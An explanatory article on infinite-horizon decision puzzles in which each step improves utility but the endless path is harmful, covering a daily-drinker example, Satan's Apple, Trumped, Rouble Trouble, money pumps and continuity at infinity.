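# Utility over an infinite horizon when every step is beneficial and the whole path is harmful

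## What does it mean for every step to help and the whole to harm?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Many textbook problems end after one or a few choices, but others have an infinite horizon, which means that another choice always follows. In some of these problems, an agent can improve its situation at every step and still end up worse off than if it had never begun.

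For example, a drinker lives forever and can have one drink a day. A drink on day t (t = 1, 2, 3, ...) adds 1/2^t to her utility, the number that measures how good her life is by her own standards. The drink on day 1 adds 1/2, the drink on day 2 adds 1/4, and so on. She loses 2 if she drinks on infinitely many days, but any finite number of drinks is harmless.

| What she does | Pleasure from drinks | Penalty | Utility |
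|---|---|---|---|
| Never drinks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drinks on day 1 only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Drinks on days 1 to 3, then stops | 0.875 | 0 | 0.875 |
| Drinks on days 1 to 10, then stops | about 0.999 | 0 | about 0.999 |
| Drinks every day except day 1 | 0.5 | 2 | −1.5 |
| Drinks every day | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Drinking on days 1 to N and then stopping gives a utility of 1/2 + 1/4 + ... + 1/2^N = 1 − 1/2^N. If the person drinks every day, the infinite sum is 1, but the penalty lowers her total to −1, which is worse than the 0 she would get by never drinking.

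No single drink accounts for the harm, because adding a drink to any plan raises its utility. Suppose she adds a drink on day t to a plan that had none that day. If the plan had finitely many drinks, it still does, and utility rises by 1/2^t. If it had infinitely many, the penalty already applied and doesn't grow, so utility again rises by 1/2^t. This also makes drinking every day hard to repair. Skipping day 1 lowers utility from −1 to −1.5, and skipping a million days would lower it too, because infinitely many drinks remain. To escape the penalty, she has to skip all but finitely many days.

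There is also no best plan. A plan with infinitely many drinks is worse than never drinking, and any plan with finitely many can be improved by adding a drink on a free day. Utility can get arbitrarily close to 1, but no plan reaches it.

The drinker's utility stays within narrow limits. Plans with finitely many drinks have utilities from 0 up to, but not including, 1, and plans with infinitely many drinks have utilities above −2 and no higher than −1. She therefore faces an infinite horizon without unbounded utility, which means a utility function with no ceiling or no floor. The reverse is also possible. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a single decision in which God lets a person choose any finite lifespan. If each extra year is worth as much as the one before, utility has no ceiling and no lifespan is best. If extra years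 are worth less and less, so that utility approaches a ceiling, there is still no best lifespan. The lack of a best option therefore does not depend on unbounded utility. It also does no harm by itself, since every lifespan the person can choose is better than all the shorter ones. The drinker is in trouble because her options also include an endless one, which is much worse than the finite ones leading up to it.

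### Histories, deviations and the value of never stopping

A history here is the complete record of what the agent does at every step, though game theorists often use the word for any sequence of actions so far. Sakahara and Sato (2025), in *Extending Games beyond the Finite Horizon*, follow a textbook by Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein in calling a history "terminal" when no further action can follow it, and they attach each player's preferences to terminal histories. The drinker's complete histories have no final entry. If 1 stands for a day with a drink and 0 for a day without, each history is an endless string of ones and zeros. For example, drinking on days 1 to 3 and then stopping for good is 1110000...

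Utility belongs to the whole string. If h is a history and h_t its entry for day t, then

u(h) = h_1/2 + h_2/4 + h_3/8 + ... − 2 × I(h),

where I(h) equals 1 if the string contains infinitely many ones and 0 otherwise. The penalty term has no date. At the end of any given day, the drinker's record up to that point is compatible with a life that incurs the penalty and with a life that avoids it, so there is no day on which the harm arrives.

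A deviation is a change to the agent's action at one or more steps of a plan. Since chance plays no part here, a plan determines the entire history, and a deviation replaces one history with another. Adding finitely many drinks to any plan raises utility by the sum of their daily values. Adding infinitely many drinks to a plan that had only finitely many adds at most 1 in pleasure and subtracts 2, so it lowers utility by at least 1. For anyone who would otherwise drink only finitely often, whether a set of individually good changes helps or harms therefore depends on whether the set is finite.

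The statistical theory of optimal stopping allows for such a case. *Optimal Stopping and Applications* defines a stopping problem with a reward y_n for stopping after n observations and a separate reward y_∞ for never stopping. If the drinker drinks daily until she quits for good, y_n is 1 − 1/2^n and y_∞ is −1. (Her full problem is larger, since she may also skip days and resume.) The general definition does not require y_∞ to equal the limit of y_n, although the two are equal in many applications. In one of the text's examples, a person watches repeated tosses of a fair coin and may stop at any time to collect the proportion of heads so far. The reward for never stopping is one half, which is also the long-run limit of that proportion. The drinker's rewards for stopping approach 1, and her reward for never stopping is 2 less than that limit.

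Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, call this kind of drop "discontinuity at infinity". Its opposite, continuity at infinity, means that choices made far enough in the future can change utility only by a vanishing amount. Utility can drop this way even if it doesn't rise at each step. In an example from *Dynamic Programming for Pure-Strategy Subgame Perfection in an Arbitrary Game* (2023), a player gets utility 1 if she leaves at any point and 0 if she never leaves. She gains nothing by waiting, so a player who wants the most utility can leave at once. The drinker has a reason to carry on each day, which makes her case more troublesome.

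### Three senses of a beneficial step

The claim that every drink helps her can mean at least three things, and they give different answers in some cases.

A step may help in the sense that taking it raises utility when all other choices stay fixed. Call such a step locally improving. Each drink is locally improving whatever she does on the other days, so on each day drinking dominates abstaining. The closest published model is the puzzle of Satan's Apple, which Arntzenius and colleagues introduced. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve wants above all to stay in the Garden of Eden and, after that, to eat as much apple as she can. God will expel her only if she takes infinitely many pieces. Each piece is worth taking, whatever other pieces she takes.

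A step may instead be better given what the agent will in fact do later, where the present choice can influence the later ones. Suppose the drinker can predict that a drink on day 1 would start a habit she would never break, while refusing it would keep her sober for life. The comparison is then between −1 for drinking and 0 for refusing, so she should refuse, even though the same drink is a locally improving step worth 0.5. Arntzenius and colleagues argue similarly that if taking the first piece would cause Eve to take all the rest, and refusing it would cause her to refuse them all, she ought to refuse it.

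The expectation that she will drink forever is not enough to make today's drink harmful. If she will drink every day from tomorrow whatever she does today, she loses 0.5 and gains nothing by refusing today's drink. So when today's choice doesn't affect her later ones, the drink is beneficial on this test too.

Finally, a step may be better only in the sense that it brings more immediate reward. This is the weakest of the tests because it leaves out the step's effects on the rest of the history. A drink that brings 0.5 in pleasure tonight and a hangover worth −1 tomorrow passes it, although the drink lowers utility by 0.5 when all other choices are fixed. In the daily drinker's case, a drink has no effects beyond its immediate reward when the other days are fixed, so immediate reward and the change in utility agree on every day.

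In *An Infinite Decision Puzzle*, Barrett and Arntzenius describe a stranger case in which the better choice at every step leads to a worse outcome overall. An agent faces an endless series of offers from a stack of numbered dollar bills. Each time, she can take one bill and keep it, or take a larger batch on condition that she hands back the lowest-numbered bill she holds, which is then destroyed. At the first offer, the batch gives her a net gain of three dollars and the single bill a gain of one. The batch also gives the greater profit at every later offer. Yet if she always takes the batch, each bill she receives eventually becomes the lowest-numbered one she holds, and she has to hand it back. After infinitely many offers she has nothing, whereas an agent who always took the single bill would have kept every bill she received.

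If the batch-taker took the single bill at the first offer and the batch at all the others, she would still hand back bills infinitely often and end with nothing. So, given her other choices, taking the larger immediate profit never improved her final wealth. Each drink, by contrast, does add to the value of the drinker's history, even if she drinks every day. Short-sightedness would therefore explain the harm to the batch-taker but not the harm to the drinker.

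### Why a finite chain of improvements cannot end in harm

A ranking is transitive if, whenever x ranks above y and y ranks above z, x also ranks above z. Suppose an agent with a transitive ranking moves through a finite chain of histories h_0, h_1, ..., h_n, each of which ranks above the one before. Since h_2 ranks above h_1 and h_1 ranks above h_0, h_2 ranks above h_0. The same reasoning then puts h_3 above h_0, and so on up to h_n. If the agent has a utility function u, the result also follows because u(h_n) − u(h_0) is the sum of the n gains along the way, and a sum of finitely many positive numbers is positive.

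The argument relies on the chain having a last member, and on every comparison using the same transitive ranking.

In the drinker's case, the chain of histories has no last member. It starts with never drinking, and each later history adds a drink on one more day. The utilities are 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, so each history is better than all those before it, as the proof requires. Drinking every day is the limit of the chain but not a member, because no finite number of added drinks produces it. The proof covers only members, so it does not apply to drinking every day.

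The harm disappears if the drinker has a last day. If she lives for seven days, she has 2^7 = 128 plans, none of which can incur the penalty, and the best is to drink every day, with a utility of 127/128. Arntzenius and colleagues use an example about clothes to explain why reasoning by dominance is safe in such cases. Someone is choosing among finitely many outfits, and one pair of trousers goes better than any other with whatever else she might wear. Because the number of outfits is finite, at least one has the highest utility, and it must include those trousers, since swapping them in would improve any outfit that lacked them. With an endless life, the drinker has infinitely many plans, and none has the highest utility. Drinking every day is therefore the right plan for a life of seventy days, or of seventy billion, but harmful for an endless one, and studying longer and longer finite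 versions of the problem would not reveal this.

Without a single transitive ranking, even a finite series of beneficial steps can end in harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* gives an example with three steps. Alex owns a computer of type C and has 100 dollars to spend. He prefers type B to type C, type A to type B, and type C to type A, and he will pay a dollar each time to trade for the type he prefers. After three trades he owns a type C computer again and has 97 dollars. Each trade was an improvement by his own preferences, but those preferences are cyclic, so no utility function can represent them. The same article describes Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who takes a thousand steps. He earns 10,000 dollars each time he raises an electric current by an amount too small to feel. He prefers each setting to the one below it, yet he would rather be at setting 0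 than at setting 1,000. If his preferences were transitive, he would have to prefer setting 1,000 to setting 0.

The agent can also have a good ranking of whole histories but judge each step by something else. The drinker with the hangovers does this if she judges by tonight's pleasure. So does a person with present bias, who gives extra weight to the current moment and whose preferences therefore change as a date approaches.

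In ordinary mathematics, the mere length of a finite chain does not matter. Sakahara and Sato reach a different answer by working in Alternative Set Theory, which they use to model quantities too large or too small for people to tell apart. For a "huge" number τ, the fractions t/τ and (t+1)/τ count as indiscernible for every t, although 0 and 1, the ends of the series, do not. Transitivity over very long chains then has to be assumed separately, and they call this assumption huge transitivity. Without it, an agent may prefer one option to another in a single round and reverse the preference when the round repeats a huge number of times. Their result does not contradict the proof above, because it uses a different number system, but it shows that the weak point of long finite chains is the agent's ability to tell neighbouring outcomes apart.

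Beneficial steps can therefore add up to a harmful whole only if there are infinitely many of them or if the steps and the whole are judged by different standards. Bartha and colleagues observe that repeated dominance reasoning in cases like Satan's Apple leads to a situation closely analogous to having intransitive preferences. The drinker's preferences, however, are transitive, because they follow a single utility function with ordinary numbers as values, and she is harmed only if she takes infinitely many steps.

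### The name

The label "drinking paradox" seems to have no settled source in decision theory. The nearest match by name, Philosophie.ch's *Drinking subject's paradox*, describes a different problem. Its subject knows before she starts that drinking more than a certain number of units will make her sick, but after a few units she falsely believes that exceeding that number will bring her ever more satisfaction. The drink changes her judgement, and the piece recommends outside help, such as a sober companion. The daily drinker makes no such mistake about any drink, and a sober companion who considered each drink separately, with the other days fixed, would have to approve every one.

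The puzzle is also unrelated to the drinker paradox, a theorem of formal logic that any non-empty pub contains someone such that, if that person is drinking, everyone there is drinking.

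## Do the classic infinite decision puzzles share one structure?

The daily drinker belongs to a family of puzzles that goes back at least to 1983. In each, an agent always takes the step that seems best and ends up with much less than she could have had. The puzzles differ in why the step seems best. In Satan's Apple, Eve gains from eating each piece whatever she does about the others. In the other puzzles, the step is a gain only if the agent later stops or the offers run out, and neither happens if she continues forever.

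### The puzzles

Of the classic puzzles, Satan's Apple is the closest to the drinker's problem. Arntzenius and colleagues number Eve's pieces 1, 2, 3 and so on but give them no sizes. They rank her two aims, staying in the Garden and eating apple, but don't say how much she values each. She eats whatever she has taken, even if God expels her.

God's rule forbids Eve from taking infinitely many pieces, however little of the apple they make up. A commenter on a blog post by Pruss (2022) notes that taking only the even-numbered pieces, or only the prime-numbered ones, would also cost Eve her place in the Garden. Suppose piece n makes up 1/2^n of the apple. Eve can stay if she takes just pieces 1 and 2, which make up three quarters of the apple, but she has to leave if she takes all the even-numbered pieces, which make up only a third.

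The puzzle has two versions. In the "synchronic" version, Eve picks her whole set of pieces in a single decision. In the "diachronic" version, she decides about piece 1, then piece 2, and so on, faster and faster, and finishes within an hour.

In Trumped, Donald Trump has just arrived in Purgatory, and God offers him a deal. If he spends tomorrow in Hell, he can spend the next two days in Heaven before returning to Purgatory forever. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. The next evening, as he is leaving Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven, for a total of four, if he spends another day in Hell. He accepts, and does the same every evening, so he spends eternity in Hell and never uses any of the days in Heaven he has earned.

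If a day in Heaven counts as 1, a day in Hell as −1 and a day in Purgatory as 0, then accepting n deals and stopping gives a total of 2n − n = n. After ten deals, Donald has spent ten days in Hell and has twenty days in Heaven ahead of him.

Arntzenius and colleagues don't say what happens after Donald refuses a deal. *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options*, a forum post that retells the story, adds the rule that anyone who refuses once never gets another offer, so Donald only has to choose how many deals to accept. Without such a rule the puzzle could disappear. If God repeated the original offer after every stay in Heaven, Donald could alternate one day in Hell with two in Heaven forever, which is an excellent result.

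John Pollock's EverBetter Wine, from a 1983 article in the journal *Noûs*, is an older and simpler related puzzle. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints it. Ordinary fine wine improves for a while and then goes bad, but Pollock imagines a bottle that improves forever and asks when to drink it. A mortal owner who cares only about the quality of the wine should drink it as late in life as she can. An immortal owner can always do better by waiting another day, but if she always waits, she never drinks it. Let w_n be the value of drinking the wine on day n, with w_1 < w_2 < w_3 and so on, and let never drinking it be worth 0. Unlike Donald, she does not suffer while she waits. She only misses out on the wine, which is still worse than drinking it on day 1.

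In Rouble Trouble, the Bank of Russia asks Donald for a million dollars in return for infinitely many offers of free money. At 12:00, it offers him roubles 1 to 10 if he burns the one with the lowest serial number. At 12:30, it offers him the next ten if he burns the lowest-numbered rouble he then holds. The next offer comes at 12:45, and the rest follow at ever shorter intervals before 1:00. Donald accepts every offer.

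Each acceptance makes him nine roubles richer, so after n offers he holds 9n roubles, numbered n + 1 to 10n. At 1:00 he has none, because he burned rouble n at the nth offer, and every offer took place before 1:00. The Russian official explains to him that the size of his pile is not a continuous function of time.

Rouble Trouble descends from Barrett and Arntzenius's puzzle about numbered dollar bills. At each offer, the agent takes either a single bill or a larger batch, and if she takes the batch she hands back her lowest-numbered bill. The nth batch contains 2^(n+1) bills, so the first three batches give her profits of 3, 7 and 15 after she returns a bill. After ten offers, an agent who always takes the batch has 4,082 bills, compared with ten for one who always takes the single bill. If the offers never end, however, always taking the batch leaves her worse off than always taking the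 single bill. Barrett and Arntzenius conclude that it is not necessarily rational to take the largest profit on each transaction.

The batches do not have to grow. *A Short Note on the Infinite Decision Puzzle* (García Fronti, 2008) presents a version in which the agent chooses between taking one bill and taking three and returning one. An agent who always takes three gains two dollars at each exchange instead of one, but still ends up with nothing.

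### When does a single step help?

Of the steps in these puzzles, only taking a piece of Satan's Apple is locally improving whatever the agent's other choices are.

| Puzzle | Step | Taking n steps, then no more | Taking the step forever | When the step helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satan's Apple | Take a piece | n pieces and a place in the Garden | The whole apple, but exile | Always |
| Trumped | Accept a deal | A net gain of n days | Hell forever | If Donald later stops |
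| EverBetter Wine | Wait a day | Wine that has aged n days longer | No wine | If the owner later drinks it |
| Rouble Trouble | Accept an offer | 9n roubles | No roubles | If he accepts finitely many offers in all |
| Barrett and Arntzenius's puzzle | Take the batch instead of one bill | All the bills except n | No bills | If the offers run out |

Eve's case works like the drinker's. One more piece never changes whether she has to leave, so she always does better to take it.

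In Donald's case, by contrast, whether he should accept a deal depends on what he will do later. Suppose he has accepted k − 1 deals and is considering the next. If he refuses, he gets k − 1. If he accepts and stops after m deals in total, he gets m, which is at least k, so accepting is better. But if he would also accept every later deal, accepting this one means Hell forever, so refusing is better. The owner of the wine faces the same comparison. If she waits past day k, she gains w_m − w_k if she drinks the wine on some later day m, and loses w_k if she never drinks it.

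The difference comes from the rules for stopping. If Eve refuses one piece, she can still take the others, so the rest of her choices can stay the same. Donald gets no later deals once he refuses one, and the owner can't keep waiting once she opens the bottle. A single choice can therefore decide whether the series ever ends for Donald and the owner, but not for Eve or the drinker.

Rouble Trouble falls between these cases. If Donald accepts only finitely many other offers, accepting one more gives him nine more roubles. If he accepts infinitely many others, he burns every rouble he receives, whether or not he accepts this one. Accepting therefore weakly dominates refusing, since it never makes him worse off and sometimes makes him better off. Taking a piece of apple, by contrast, strictly dominates refusing it, because Eve gains in every case.

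In Barrett and Arntzenius's puzzle, taking the batch never adds to the agent's final holdings if the offers go on forever. Suppose she takes the batch only finitely often and the single bill at all the other offers. She draws at least one bill every time, so she eventually works through the entire stack. The larger batches only give her sooner the bills she would have received anyway, and she has to return one bill for each batch. She still ends up with infinitely many bills, but each batch leaves her with one bill fewer that she could otherwise have kept. If she takes the batch infinitely often, she ends up with nothing, and changing one of her choices makes no difference. The batch helps only if the offers stop, as in the ten-offer case.

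### Which puzzles does a correct forecast dissolve?

Arntzenius and colleagues think that Donald makes the same mistake in Trumped and Rouble Trouble, which is to consider each offer without asking which later offers he will accept. They introduce Satan's Apple as a harder case because Eve can correctly predict which later pieces she will take and still have a reason to take each piece.

In Trumped, a correct forecast defeats the argument for accepting every deal. If Donald knows that he would accept all the later deals, he should refuse today's, even if it is the first. But the forecast does not give him a good place to stop. Suppose he expects to refuse the hundredth deal. He would do better to accept it and refuse a later one, so refusing it is right only if he would otherwise accept every deal after it. Accepting the hundred-and-first would then be a mistake, because he would be choosing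 Hell forever when he could have stopped with a net gain of a hundred days. So if Donald knows for certain how he would respond to each deal, at least one of his responses must be wrong given the later ones.

The same holds for the wine. The immortal owner should drink it on day 100 only if she would otherwise never drink it, and in that case she would also be wrong not to drink it on day 101. She can learn from a correct forecast that waiting is not always beneficial, but she cannot learn from it when to drink.

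In Rouble Trouble, the forecast has a weaker effect. If Donald knows he will accept infinitely many later offers whatever he does now, the current offer is worth nothing to him, and he has no reason to accept or refuse it. If he expects to accept only finitely many others, the offer is worth nine roubles and he should accept it. But if he reasoned this second way at every offer, he would accept them all, and his expectation would turn out to be false. Knowing what he will do can still save him the million dollars, because he should not pay for the offers if he knows he will end up with no roubles.

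Foresight helps most in Barrett and Arntzenius's puzzle, but the agent needs to know about the offers as well as about herself. As the puzzle is stated, she does not know how many times she will face the choice. If she knew that the offers would never end, she could decide to take the single bill every time. She would then get the whole stack, and switching to the batch at any offer would not get her more.

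As with the drinker, a correct forecast does not change which choice is better for Eve, as long as her present choice does not affect her later ones. Even if she knows that God will expel her, she does better with piece 1 than without it.

### The drop at infinity

Bartha and colleagues describe "discontinuity at infinity" generally enough to cover these differences. They consider an infinite sequence of choices c_1, c_2, c_3, ..., each of which some plausible principle seems to support. The sequence approaches a "limit choice" c_∞, but the utility of that choice, u(c_∞), is far below the limit of the utilities u(c_n).

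A sequence of plans approaches a limit plan if, for each step, every plan from some point in the sequence onward makes the same choice at that step as the limit plan. Let c_n be the plan of taking only the first n pieces of apple. Every plan from c_50 onward includes piece 50, and in general every plan from c_k onward includes piece k, so the plans approach the plan of taking every piece. Eve stays in the Garden under each c_n but is expelled under the limit plan.

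The other puzzles have this structure too. Accepting n deals and then stopping is worth n, which grows without bound, but the limit plan, accepting every deal, leads to Hell forever. Drinking the wine on day n is worth more as n increases, but the limit plan is never to drink it. In Rouble Trouble, accepting the first n offers leaves Donald with 9n roubles, but accepting all of them leaves him with none. In Barrett and Arntzenius's puzzle, taking the batch at the first n offers and the single bill from then on leaves the agent with infinitely many bills for every n, but the limit plan, always taking the batch, leaves her with nothing.

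In this last sequence, the agent's final wealth does not rise from one plan to the next, so a drop at infinity can occur even when the steps add nothing. Arntzenius and colleagues describe an extreme case in a footnote, where Fred must say "0" or "1" on each of infinitely many occasions and wins a big prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins. He wins if he says "0" on the first n occasions and "1" ever after, however large n is. As n grows, these plans approach the plan of always saying "0", which wins nothing.

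All the puzzles share the drop, but different principles lead agents towards it. Eve reasons by strict dominance. Donald in Purgatory and the owner of the wine compare stopping now with stopping a little later. The agent with the dollar bills looks for the largest profit on each transaction. Bartha and colleagues can include all these cases because they require only that a plausible principle *appear* to support each choice. Eve's principle correctly describes the effect of her choice, while the other agents leave out something about what will happen later.

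The puzzles do not all lack a best plan, and lacking one is separate from having a drop. The person who chooses a finite lifespan has no best option, but she faces no drop. Barrett and Arntzenius's puzzle has both a drop and a best plan, which is to take the single bill every time. Fred has infinitely many plans that win the prize. One commenter on *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options* says that none of the examples he could construct with both infinitely many decisions and a maximum utility was paradoxical or even difficult. Barrett and Arntzenius's puzzle and Fred's game seem to be such examples.

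### Endless lives and infinitely many acts in an hour

Some of these puzzles take forever, while others fit infinitely many acts into an hour or less. A series of infinitely many acts completed in a finite time is called a supertask. Many philosophers have doubted that supertasks are possible, but whether those doubts matter depends on the puzzle.

Rouble Trouble depends on a supertask. Suppose the Bank instead made Donald one offer a day forever. He would have 9n roubles after the nth day. He would burn every particular rouble at some point, but he would always have some to spend. He loses everything in the original only because the story includes a moment, 1:00, when all the offers are over. The puzzle about the agent with the dollar bills depends on such a moment too.

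Trumped and the wine puzzle both need an endless life, but neither needs a supertask, in which infinitely many acts are completed in a finite time. A supertask would remove the problem. Suppose God squeezed all of Donald's stays in Hell into one hour, with half an hour for the first, a quarter for the second and so on, and still credited him with two days in Heaven for each. After the hour, Donald could enjoy an endless stay in Heaven. In the original, he never collects his reward because another day in Hell always comes first. Likewise, if the wine went through all its improvements in an hour, its owner could wait until the hour was over and then drink it.

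In Satan's Apple, Eve can make all her choices within an hour or in a single decision. If she instead took one piece a day forever, there would be no day on which God could expel her, because on any date she would have taken only finitely many pieces. The penalty for daily drinking avoids this problem because it applies to the drinker's whole history, not to any particular day.

Critics of Barrett and Arntzenius's puzzle have concentrated on the supertask. According to García Fronti, Machina objected in 2000 that the agent's final state is not well defined, and Pulier objected the same year that the infinite sum of her gains is not. Barrett and Arntzenius replied in *Why the Infinite Decision Puzzle is Puzzling* (2002) that both critics had misunderstood the puzzle and the nature of supertasks. One can follow each bill separately instead of adding up the gains. If the agent always takes the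 batch, bill k goes from the bank to her, returns to the bank at the kth exchange, and never moves again. So every bill is back at the bank when the exchanges are over.

García Fronti defends this reply with two points from the philosopher Paul Benacerraf. A property that every stage of a supertask has may be missing at the end, and the state of the world just after a supertask need not follow from the stages before it. The first point explains how the agent can grow richer at every stage and still end up with nothing. The second also creates a problem for the puzzle, because it means the rules of exchange alone cannot establish that the agent has no bills at the end. We must also assume that a bill returned to the bank for good is still there when the exchanges are over. This seems hard to deny for ordinary objects, but someone who assumed instead that the *number* of bills in her hands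 cannot suddenly fall would get the opposite answer. García Fronti notes that the agent might end up with infinitely many bills in a physical world where nobody could track individual bills, such as a quantum-mechanical one.

Barrett and Arntzenius also considered whether the puzzle depends on infinite wealth or infinite energy. In one variant, each bill is worth less than the one before, so the agent's total wealth is always finite. In another, the bills lie closer and closer to the line between the bank and the agent, so the total energy needed to move them is finite if a single move has no minimum energy. They accept that the agent must face an infinite sequence of decisions.

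These arguments matter for Rouble Trouble and its ancestor, but they don't solve the wider problem. Someone who thinks supertasks are impossible can set aside both puzzles and the hour-long version of Satan's Apple. Trumped, EverBetter Wine and the daily drinker remain, because they require only an endless life. The version of Satan's Apple in which Eve makes a single choice also remains. What an agent should do depends on how her possible patterns of choice lead to results, and she can have infinitely many patterns available even if she never completes infinitely many acts.

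### The comparison with intransitive preferences

Timing matters again when Bartha and colleagues compare these cases to intransitive preferences. Philosophers often use a money pump to argue that intransitive preferences are irrational. Alex's computer trades are one example, since he paid to get back to the type he started with. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) uses a similar cycle of three swaps. According to the book, such an argument establishes a requirement of rationality by showing that otherwise rational people who violate it would sometimes pay for something they could have kept for free, even when they knew in advance what choices they would face.

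Bartha and colleagues say that the agents in their examples are open to a money pump too, although their preferences have no obvious defect. Eve, for example, might start with no pieces of apple and, within an hour, accept every piece as Satan offers them in turn. Before God passes judgement, Satan could offer to take all the pieces back for a small fee. Eve would rather pay than leave the Garden, so she would pay and again have no pieces.

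Eve's case only partly resembles a cycle. In Gustafsson's example, the person prefers the result of each swap to what she had before, and three swaps bring her back to the start. Eve also prefers each of her finite sets of pieces to the one before it, but she does not prefer the complete set to any of them, and she reaches it only by making infinitely many swaps. Her ranking of the possible sets can be transitive, like the drinker's.

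Bartha and colleagues examine several ways Eve might escape the money pump, including commitments about her later choices. They conclude that if these fail, the examples show that money pump arguments are invalid, since an agent could fall victim to a pump without being irrational. An opponent could reply that only finite pumps were meant to count as evidence of irrationality. That would protect Gustafsson's argument against cyclic preferences, which needs only three swaps, but the opponent would have to explain why the number of trades matters.

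Arntzenius and colleagues give such a reason. They question the Deal Agglomeration Principle, which says that someone who judges each deal in a package favourable on its own is committed to judging the whole package favourable. Eve judges each piece favourable whatever other pieces she takes, but she rightly judges taking all of them disastrous. The principle therefore fails for infinite packages, although a finite package of such deals is always favourable. Trumped would not show this, because whether Donald's deals are favourable depends on what he does later.

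Eve's money pump also depends on timing, because Satan can sell her a way out only after she has accepted every piece and before God expels her. The daily drinker never reaches such a moment, because on every day she has had only finitely many drinks and has incurred no penalty that she could pay to remove.

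## Which utility functions rule the harm out?

The drinker comes to harm because drinking every day is worth far less than the finite plans that approach it. The usual condition for excluding such sudden drops in the limit is continuity at infinity, which also forbids sudden rises. Without drops, an agent who takes infinitely many improving steps ends up better off than when she began. She can also recognise a best plan by checking one step at a time, because there are no sudden rises.

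### Continuity at infinity

A utility function is continuous at infinity if d_t goes to 0 as t grows, where d_t is the supremum of the differences in utility between histories that agree on their first t steps. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2015), in *Does Backwards Induction Imply Subgame Perfection?*, credit the condition to a 1983 paper by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine. Equivalently, they require that for every ε > 0 there is a K such that any two histories that coincide up to step K differ in utility by less than ε.

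Without the penalty, the drinker's utility function would meet this condition, because two records that agree on the first t days could differ only in the later drinks, which are worth at most 1/2^t in total. With the penalty, d_t is 2 + 1/2^t, because one person might enjoy nearly all the remaining pleasure and eventually stop, avoiding the penalty, while another with the same record through day t might drink rarely but forever. So however many days have passed, more than 2 units of utility still depend on what the drinker does later.

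Economists often satisfy the condition by discounting later rewards. *Infinite Horizon Extensive Form Games, Coalgebraically* (Capucci, Ghani and colleagues, 2021) shows that the condition holds for a repeated game in which the weight on payoffs shrinks by a fixed factor each round.

Suppose each history in a sequence h_1, h_2, h_3, ... has higher utility than the one before, and the sequence approaches a history h. If the utility function is continuous at infinity, then h has higher utility than every history in the sequence.

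To prove this, pick any positive ε. By continuity at infinity, there is a t such that histories that agree on their first t steps differ in utility by less than ε. Since the sequence approaches h, all its members from some point on agree with h on those t steps, so their utilities are within ε of u(h). This is true for every ε, so the utilities u(h_1), u(h_2), u(h_3), and so on converge to u(h). Each utility is higher than the last, so u(h) is greater than all of them.

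For the drinker, let h_n be the history in which she drinks on the first n days only. These histories keep improving and approach drinking every day, as the proof requires. The proof fails at the inference that their utilities must therefore approach the utility of drinking every day, because the utility of h_n differs from it by 2 − 1/2^n. This gap widens as n grows, even though h_n matches drinking every day on more days.

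An endless plan can still be bad when utility is continuous at infinity. In Capucci and colleagues' version of the dollar auction, two people take turns bidding for a dollar. Each bid costs a nonrefundable ten cents, and whoever quits leaves the dollar to the other. If neither ever quits, both lose without limit. Capucci and colleagues measure payoffs on a scale that compresses large losses, so that a huge finite loss counts as close to an infinite one. On that scale, the payoffs are continuous at infinity. The losses grow with each bid, so a long finite auction is already ruinous. The drinker, by contrast, is harmed only if she never stops, since even a billion days of drinking do her no harm.

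### Drops, rises and the existence of a best plan

A utility function u is upper semicontinuous if, whenever a sequence of histories approaches h and their utilities approach a number L, u(h) is at least L, so utility never drops in the limit. It is lower semicontinuous if u(h) is always at most L, so utility never jumps up in the limit. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger show that when the agent has finitely many options at each step, continuity at infinity is the same as ordinary continuity, which means having both properties.

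The guarantee about improvements needs only upper semicontinuity. If the utilities u(h_1), u(h_2), ... rise towards L, then L is greater than all of them, and upper semicontinuity ensures that u(h) is at least L. An agent whose utility function sometimes rises in the limit but never drops therefore can't be made worse off by an endless series of improvements, as the drinker is.

The drinker's utility function has both kinds of jump. Any history with infinitely many drinks is the limit, as n grows, of histories that match it for n days and contain no drinks afterward. Those histories carry no penalty but the limit does, so utility drops by 2 at the limit. Any history with finitely many drinks is the limit of histories that match it for n days and contain a drink every day afterward. Those histories all carry the penalty but the limit does not, so utility rises by 2 at the limit. Her utility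 function is therefore discontinuous at every history.

Upper semicontinuity also ensures that a best plan exists, provided that the agent has finitely many options at each step. Define the attainable value as the smallest number that the utility of no history still open to her exceeds, even if no history reaches it. Let V be the attainable value at the start. Since she has finitely many options at step 1, at least one of them keeps the attainable value at V. The same is true at every later step, so she can choose such an option each time and produce a complete history h.

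So far, nothing shows that h itself is worth V. But for every t, some history that shares the first t steps of h has a utility within 1/t of V. These histories approach h, and their utilities approach V. Since utility does not drop in the limit, u(h) is at least V, so no history is better than h. (If utility had no ceiling, the same construction would give h a utility above every number, which is impossible. So upper semicontinuity with finitely many options per step also implies a ceiling.)

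The drinker has two options a day and no best plan, so her utility function has to drop somewhere. The same reasoning applies to the immortal owner of the EverBetter Wine, who can only wait or drink.

The number of options matters because an agent with infinitely many options at a single step may have no best plan even if her utility function is continuous. For example, the person who can choose any finite lifespan has no best option. She makes only one decision, and nothing she does afterwards affects her utility, so any two histories that agree on step 1 have the same utility and continuity at infinity holds trivially.

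Mathematicians express the difference in terms of compactness. A set of options is compact if every infinite sequence drawn from it has a subsequence that approaches a member of the set. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger prove that the set of histories is compact when every decision offers finitely many options. Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, describes a choice of any amount of money from $0 up to, but not including, $100. The amounts $50, $75, $87.50 and so on approach $100, which is not available. Adding $100 to the options makes the set compact and the choice easy. The drinker's improving plans approach a plan that is already among her options, but that plan is terrible.

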